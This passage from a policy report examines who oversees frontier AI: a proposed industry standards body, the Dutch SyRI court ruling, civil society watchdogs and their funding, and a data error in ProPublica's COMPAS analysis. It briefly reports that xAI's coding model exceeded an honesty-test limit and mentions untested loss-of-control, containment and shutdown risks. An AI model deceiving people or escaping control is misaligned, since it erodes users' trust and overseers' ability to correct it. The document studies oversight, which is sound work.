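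In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. If the tests proved reliable, passing them could become compulsory, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

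FINRA answers to a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the SEC would also oversee the AI body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on a standards body with its competitors. The plan no longer includes SEC oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a body without government oversight, which the three companies hope to launch by early 2027. They call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

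Opposition from other technology companies helps explain the change. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, writes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, summarises The Information's report in Chinese and adds that the White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator. The draft stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected.

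SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their voluntary safety promises, and accredit auditors. Shared rules would make civil society's work easier because a watchdog could check several companies against the same text instead of arguing about what each company's framework means.

But civil society has no guaranteed place in the organisation. Hassabis proposed a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He did not reserve seats for consumer groups, children's charities or civil rights organisations. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, is on a list of possible science advisers, although the organisers had not yet approached everyone on it. Her appointment would bring experience of independent testing, but would create a conflict of interest if SAFA accredited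 METR.

Austin objects that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC supervises it, and SAFA has no such supervisor. The lack of a supervisor matters most for accreditation, because companies that fund the body deciding who may audit them could shut out a critical evaluator without refusing it access directly. Brundage and colleagues' version is safer in this respect because the government approves the standards.

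The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes a larger role for civil society. Published in July, before the companies' plan took shape, it argues that institutions with a record of serving the public should run the evaluations. For example, the research organisation RAND could contribute expertise in national security, and the Center for Democracy & Technology could contribute knowledge of civil rights. Companies would commit money and model access together for several years, making it harder to withdraw either quietly. This would give nonprofits substantive work and some security while they do it, both of which a single board seat might fail to provide.

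### When the state runs the system: the SyRI judgment

These proposals are mainly about private developers. Governments also use AI on their own citizens, which makes the state both the overseer and the operator. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to combine personal data and flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It used the system in what officials called problem neighbourhoods.

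The Hague District Court's *Uitspraak Nº C-09-550982-HA ZA 18-388 (English)* (2020) lists five organisations and two individuals as claimants. The organisations were a lawyers' committee for human rights, two privacy and civil rights groups, an association of psychotherapists' practices, and a national council representing benefit recipients. *Dutch anti-fraud system violates human rights, court rules* (Jacobson, 2020) reports that the largest Dutch trade union federation joined them. ASIL reports that Philip Alston, the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, sent the court a brief supporting their concerns.

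On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020)). It found that the government's interest in catching fraud did not justify the intrusion into people's lives. According to Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, the two main reasons were that nobody outside could understand or check the system and that it risked discriminating against poor people and migrants. The court ordered the government to stop using SyRI (ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands*).

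The claimants won without testing the software. They could not have measured how often it flagged innocent people, because the government had kept the risk model secret. That secrecy was part of what made the system unlawful, whereas in most of the other cases a company's secrecy limited what critics could prove.

A regulator would have struggled to get the same result, because Dutch law expressly allowed the government to use SyRI. The Dutch data protection authority can penalise public bodies for breaking the law, and it fined the tax office in 2021 and 2022. But it applies the legislation that parliament has passed, whereas a Dutch court can refuse to apply a law that conflicts with an international treaty. Hartmann and colleagues add that regulators are not genuinely independent when they audit state-run systems. A hired auditor would have been even less useful, because the ministry would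 have chosen and paid it, and an audit of whether SyRI followed the SyRI legislation might well have found no violations.

A proposal for American courts has the same weakness. Caputo suggests that judges should defer to agencies that have audited their AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, including 445 they classed as high-impact. Deference would encourage agencies to test their systems, but the SyRI case shows why people also need to be able to challenge the standards themselves.

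### Where the three can replace one another

Civil society groups, assurance providers and regulators are interchangeable mainly for tests of released products. A charity, a testing company or a regulator's laboratory could measure how often a public chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice, and the result would depend on the method and the budget. Inside a company, a nonprofit and a commercial auditor with the same skills, working on the same terms, could do much the same technical work. A government tester could do it too, and might not need the company's consent.

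Civil society groups need a regulator or a court to obtain hidden records and impose a remedy. Regulators also need civil society groups, because people who have suffered harm often go to a charity first and because these groups can publish while officials are still deciding whether to open a case. Kentucky, for example, drew on a nonprofit's rating in its complaint against Character.AI.

Assurance providers can supply the technical judgement that regulators and most campaign groups lack. But they need a legal right of access, so that a company cannot shut them out after an unfavourable report. They also need outside critics who can object when a company's terms are too narrow.

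In the loss-of-control example, oversight would work best if the watchdog noticed that the system card contains no assessment, the regulator then demanded the file, and an auditor the company did not choose finally judged whether the tests were good enough. California has the first two steps in some form, through the Midas Project and the attorney general's subpoenas, but SB 53 does not provide for the independent audit.

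## Advocacy, funding and representation: how far civil society oversight can be relied on

Anyone can start a nonprofit, test a chatbot and publish the result without a licence, and no professional body can bar them from doing so. Readers therefore have to decide for themselves how far to trust these watchdogs. There is reason for caution, because many of the groups also campaign, all of them depend on funders, the best equipped are in a few rich countries, and they sometimes get things wrong.

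### Groups that assess and campaign

On 29 September 2026 a group of civil society organisations called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI. They defined it as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm to people. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the number of supporters. They wanted governments to ban the development, financing and sale of these models and start negotiating a treaty, companies to stop work on them, and investors to pause funding. According to the text in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), the conditions for lifting the moratorium include:

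- independent assessment and certification of each model before release, covering containment and shutdown
- disclosure of safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests
- legal duties to prevent harm to human rights and the environment, with criminal liability for executives
- a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control
- strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance

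The first condition requires a kind of assurance that doesn't exist yet. As Ajeya Cotra has pointed out, there are no settled tests for loss of control, so no assessor could honestly issue the certificate. A moratorium on these terms could last many years.

The signatories include members of IFEX, an international network of free expression groups, and organisations that work on labour rights, racial justice and the environment. They wrote that they had "consistently documented these harms", so by their own account they gather evidence as well as campaign. One signatory, the Nigerian press freedom group Media Rights Agenda, keeps a public database of attacks on free expression, but the database does not assess AI systems.

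Two American nonprofits with similar aims do assess AI directly. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives companies credit for endorsing one of the institute's own campaigns. The institute also signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with the campaign groups ControlAI and Pause AI. In *Statement*, its co-founder Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls to pace AI development but wanted practical measures to follow. The Center for AI Safety helped create MASK, the honesty test that xAI used to set a limit for its own models. According to Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, the center is also collecting signatures for a "global slowdown through international agreements" and plans to deliver them to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

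A group that already wants a technology stopped has a reason to find fault with it, and critics use this to dismiss its findings. US officials pointed to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's campaigning when they justified the visa bans. The usual reply is that anyone can check a published method, whoever used it. That reply is strong for MASK, because xAI itself chose the test and set the limit that its coding model exceeded, whatever the test's makers think about slowing AI down. A group may also campaign because of the evidence it has found, as when a doctor who has studied lung cancer campaigns against smoking.

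Readers can check only what a group publishes. Suppose a group tests 20 sound products, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one product fails is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the group publishes only the failure, its readers will see a real test and a reasonable method, and reach the wrong conclusion. If somebody repeated the test, they would probably discover the mistake.

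Groups that campaign are more tempted to leave out results that show no problem, while companies have the opposite temptation with their own tests. It is therefore reasonable to ask a campaigning group for everything it tested, but not to ignore what it found. Its findings are also more credible when they don't suit its campaign, as when AI Forensics found that sexualised images had become much rarer on X after the company's fixes.

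### Who pays

Many groups that refuse money from AI companies depend on fortunes made in technology. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $660 million in 2021. The Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million in 2022 from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November. The exchange's bankruptcy team later investigated the payments. Luminate, which helps fund AI Forensics, gets its money from eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar.

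Buterin's gift and METR's $71 million can't be compared as annual incomes. The gift was a single donation whose value depended on when the institute sold the coins, and the $71 million consists of commitments that METR may spend over several years.

A technology industry donor to a civil society group may also own part of a company that the group assesses. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to found the Future of Life Institute and led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Anthropic came first in the institute's index, but it also came first in two other scorecards, so its ranking is weak evidence of favouritism. A competitor could still fairly raise Tallinn's ties to both organisations, or Common Sense Media's alliance with OpenAI.

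Donors also influence which questions researchers study. In *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, published by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute says that in India, funders readily support work with AI companies on safeguards but drop researchers who ask whether policing or welfare needs AI at all. "There is no money for that research," she says. This is one person's account of one country, but if she is right, checking published reports would not reveal the bias, because the unfunded reports were never written.

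Assurance providers have a more direct conflict of interest, because the company they assess often pays them. In the best-known case, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved accounts that hid much of the energy company Enron's debt. It earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. US law now bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. For AI evaluators, similar limits are mainly voluntary, such as the ban on other significant business in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter.

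Regulators get their money from taxes or compulsory fees. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms pay the European Commission a yearly supervision fee, capped at 0.05% of worldwide net income. A company with a profit of $60 billion would pay at most $30 million, and one with no profit would pay nothing. A company that dislikes an investigation can't withhold the fee. But it can lobby the politicians who appoint the regulator's leaders and set its powers, or hire the regulator's staff, which is how capture usually happens.

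A nonprofit with several unconnected donors has some protection from donor pressure because it can lose one and keep operating, but a nonprofit that relies on a single donor may be no more independent than an auditor with a single client.

### Who is able to take part

Only 17% of respondents to the CIVICUS survey said their organisations try to influence how AI is developed, deployed or regulated. About a third would like to, and nearly half do no such work. CIVICUS quotes a respondent numbered 201, which suggests at least about 200 responses. With a random sample of 200, the margin of error on the 17% would be about 5 percentage points. Self-selection is probably a bigger problem, because groups with an interest in AI had more reason to reply. The share among all civil society organisations may well be lower.

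Respondents often reported obstacles more basic than a lack of access to models. When asked what prevented them from exercising oversight, 45% cited secrecy about when and how organisations use AI, and 38% cited developers' secrecy about how the systems work. In Argentina, several organisations filed freedom of information requests about a government unit set up to use AI for security, and got no answer. A Nigerian respondent said the country lacked local experts who could audit face recognition for bias. A respondent in Afghanistan said their organisation did no advocacy on AI because of security concerns and restrictions on its work.

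Groups that do take part in evaluations may have little control over them. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, along with three joint tests by an international network of AI safety institutes. They asked who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and access to models. The combinations give four types:

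| | Others control the resources | The evaluator controls at least some resources |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator designs the tests | "Dependent innovation": it can't run or sustain them alone | "Constrained independence": it runs them, but has trouble expanding or continuing |
| Others design most of the tests | "Extractive collaboration": it supplies data, languages or tasks | "Execution without design": it runs other people's tests |

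In the African projects, evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the resources were at most partly independent. Kenya's AI Safety Institute is an example. For a joint test of AI agents in 2025, its researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the work, and the published record doesn't show Kenya running any models.

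Money is only part of the explanation. Most members of the network are from high-income countries, and the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. The EU's AI Office is not short of money, but it ran tests that others had designed.

The study relies on documents, so it can't show that Kenya would have been unable to run the test itself. Adan and colleagues also treat a charitable grant as money the evaluator controls, but free credits from an AI company as only partly under the evaluator's control. Their treatment of the grant seems right while it lasts, though a donor can decline to renew it. The sample was also small. Of more than 200 candidate sources, 47 went through an eligibility check, and 12 projects met the criteria.

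A lack of civil society reports of AI harm from a country is therefore very weak evidence that AI is doing no harm there. For example, a chatbot's safeguards might fail more often in Kiswahili than in English, and years could pass before anyone with the means to test this did so.

Civil society is also not fully united. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters on AI published between July and October 2026. One from employees of frontier AI companies gathered 1,386 signatures. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter had more than 200 by then, and one from researchers at two American think tanks had 141. The fourth, on human rights, had 84 signatories, mostly from Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the rich world.

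All four groups wanted independent oversight, but relatively few people signed more than one letter. The human rights letter placed more weight on existing inequality and on countries whose regulators lack capacity. Pielemeier is not neutral, since he directs an organisation that co-leads the project behind that letter, but anyone can check the overlap from the lists of signatories. For a government, consulting evaluators in California and London is not a substitute for consulting people in Nairobi or São Paulo.

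Coalitions from poorer countries have made a similar complaint about who owns the technology. In July 2026 two of them, with 45 and 26 member organisations, told a United Nations forum that a few American and Chinese companies controlled over 90% of AI data centre capacity, according to CADE.

Local groups can contribute a lot without running a model. Forus' *The Illusion of Governance* (2026) describes how people displaced by war in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo turn to local organisations when registration or identity checks keep them from getting aid. These organisations give legal guidance and record complaints, and could notice a faulty system long before a regulator did. The article is weaker evidence about AI. It ends with the case of a displaced woman whom a system rejected because it couldn't read her face, but it names no system, agency or date, so nobody could verify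 the case or get the fault fixed.

### An error in ProPublica's data

In 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, published one of the most influential investigations of an algorithm, and a mistake in it went unreported for about three years. The investigation examined COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. ProPublica analyzed records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, the software had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. ProPublica called the software biased against Black people.

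The maker, Northpointe, replied that a rating meant about the same for both groups. Of the defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of the Black ones and 59% of the white ones did reoffend. Both sets of figures were correct. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how they are connected:

false positive rate = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *V*)/*V*] × (1 − *M*)

In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score can't have equal values for both groups on all three of these measures: the share of flagged people who reoffend, the share of reoffenders it misses, and the share of non-reoffenders it flags. Whether the software was biased therefore depended on which kind of error mattered most, and ProPublica's headline did not convey that choice.

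The mistake was in *p*. To know that somebody has not reoffended within two years, a researcher needs two years of records. ProPublica required this for people who had not reoffended but not for those who had, so it kept reoffenders who should have been excluded because COMPAS had assessed them too recently. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found that the main dataset contained over 40% more reoffenders than it should have. Correcting this lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

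ProPublica's data included too many people who had reoffended. This didn't change its central finding, because a false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend. But the error made COMPAS look better at prediction than it was. If the extra people were removed and COMPAS flagged the same share of the remaining reoffenders, the proportion of flagged people who went on to reoffend would fall from about 61% to about 52%.

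Barenstein could find the error because ProPublica had put its data online. The correction came after many researchers had already used the same data in their own studies of fairness.

No one was obliged to look for that mistake. Financial auditors have stricter duties. Under US auditing standards, an auditor who learns after signing a report that the accounts were materially wrong must press the company to tell the people relying on them. If the company refuses, the auditor must notify those people and the regulators. An evaluator of AI systems generally has no such duty unless its contract or its own policy creates one.

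A regulator must normally hear a company's side and give reasons for its decision, and a court can overturn it. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the supervision fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to set the method of calculation. The court left the decisions in force temporarily so that the Commission could set the method again. A company can sue a charity over a false and damaging claim, but that would not have helped with ProPublica's error, because the error made the product look better than it was.

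### Practices that make the work more reliable

Some groups already do much of what would let outsiders catch such mistakes, although few do all of it.

| Practice | Already in use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Open data | ParentsTogether Action published its chatbot transcripts, and SaferAI the reasons for each score | Groups can't publish abuse images or private chats, and companies redact evidence from inside access |
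| Disclosed funding and ties | AI Forensics names its funders; METR reported the free AI usage it got from OpenAI | Disclosure varies from group to group, and a list of donors rarely shows their investments |
| Right of reply | The *Gender Shades* researchers sent companies their results before publication | Some companies don't answer, and others may use the time to prepare a lawsuit |
| Replication | Other researchers tested face analysis products again on new photographs | Chatbots change often, and donors may prefer to fund new findings |
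| Published corrections | Barenstein corrected ProPublica's figures from outside | Few groups commit themselves to reviewing old reports |

A right of reply works best with a deadline. The company can point out factual errors, and the civil society group can publish on time even if the company doesn't answer. The Business and Human Rights Centre invites companies to respond to human rights allegations through a standing procedure, its Company Response Mechanism.

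Voluntary disclosure of donors also makes it harder for a company to justify intrusive demands such as OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics.

Replication is probably the cheapest way for groups that test released products to make their findings more reliable. Two charities could each rerun a random tenth of the other's prompts before publication. They would then discover any disagreement about what counts as harmful before a company's lawyers could point it out. A group in Nairobi could also run the same prompts in Kiswahili.
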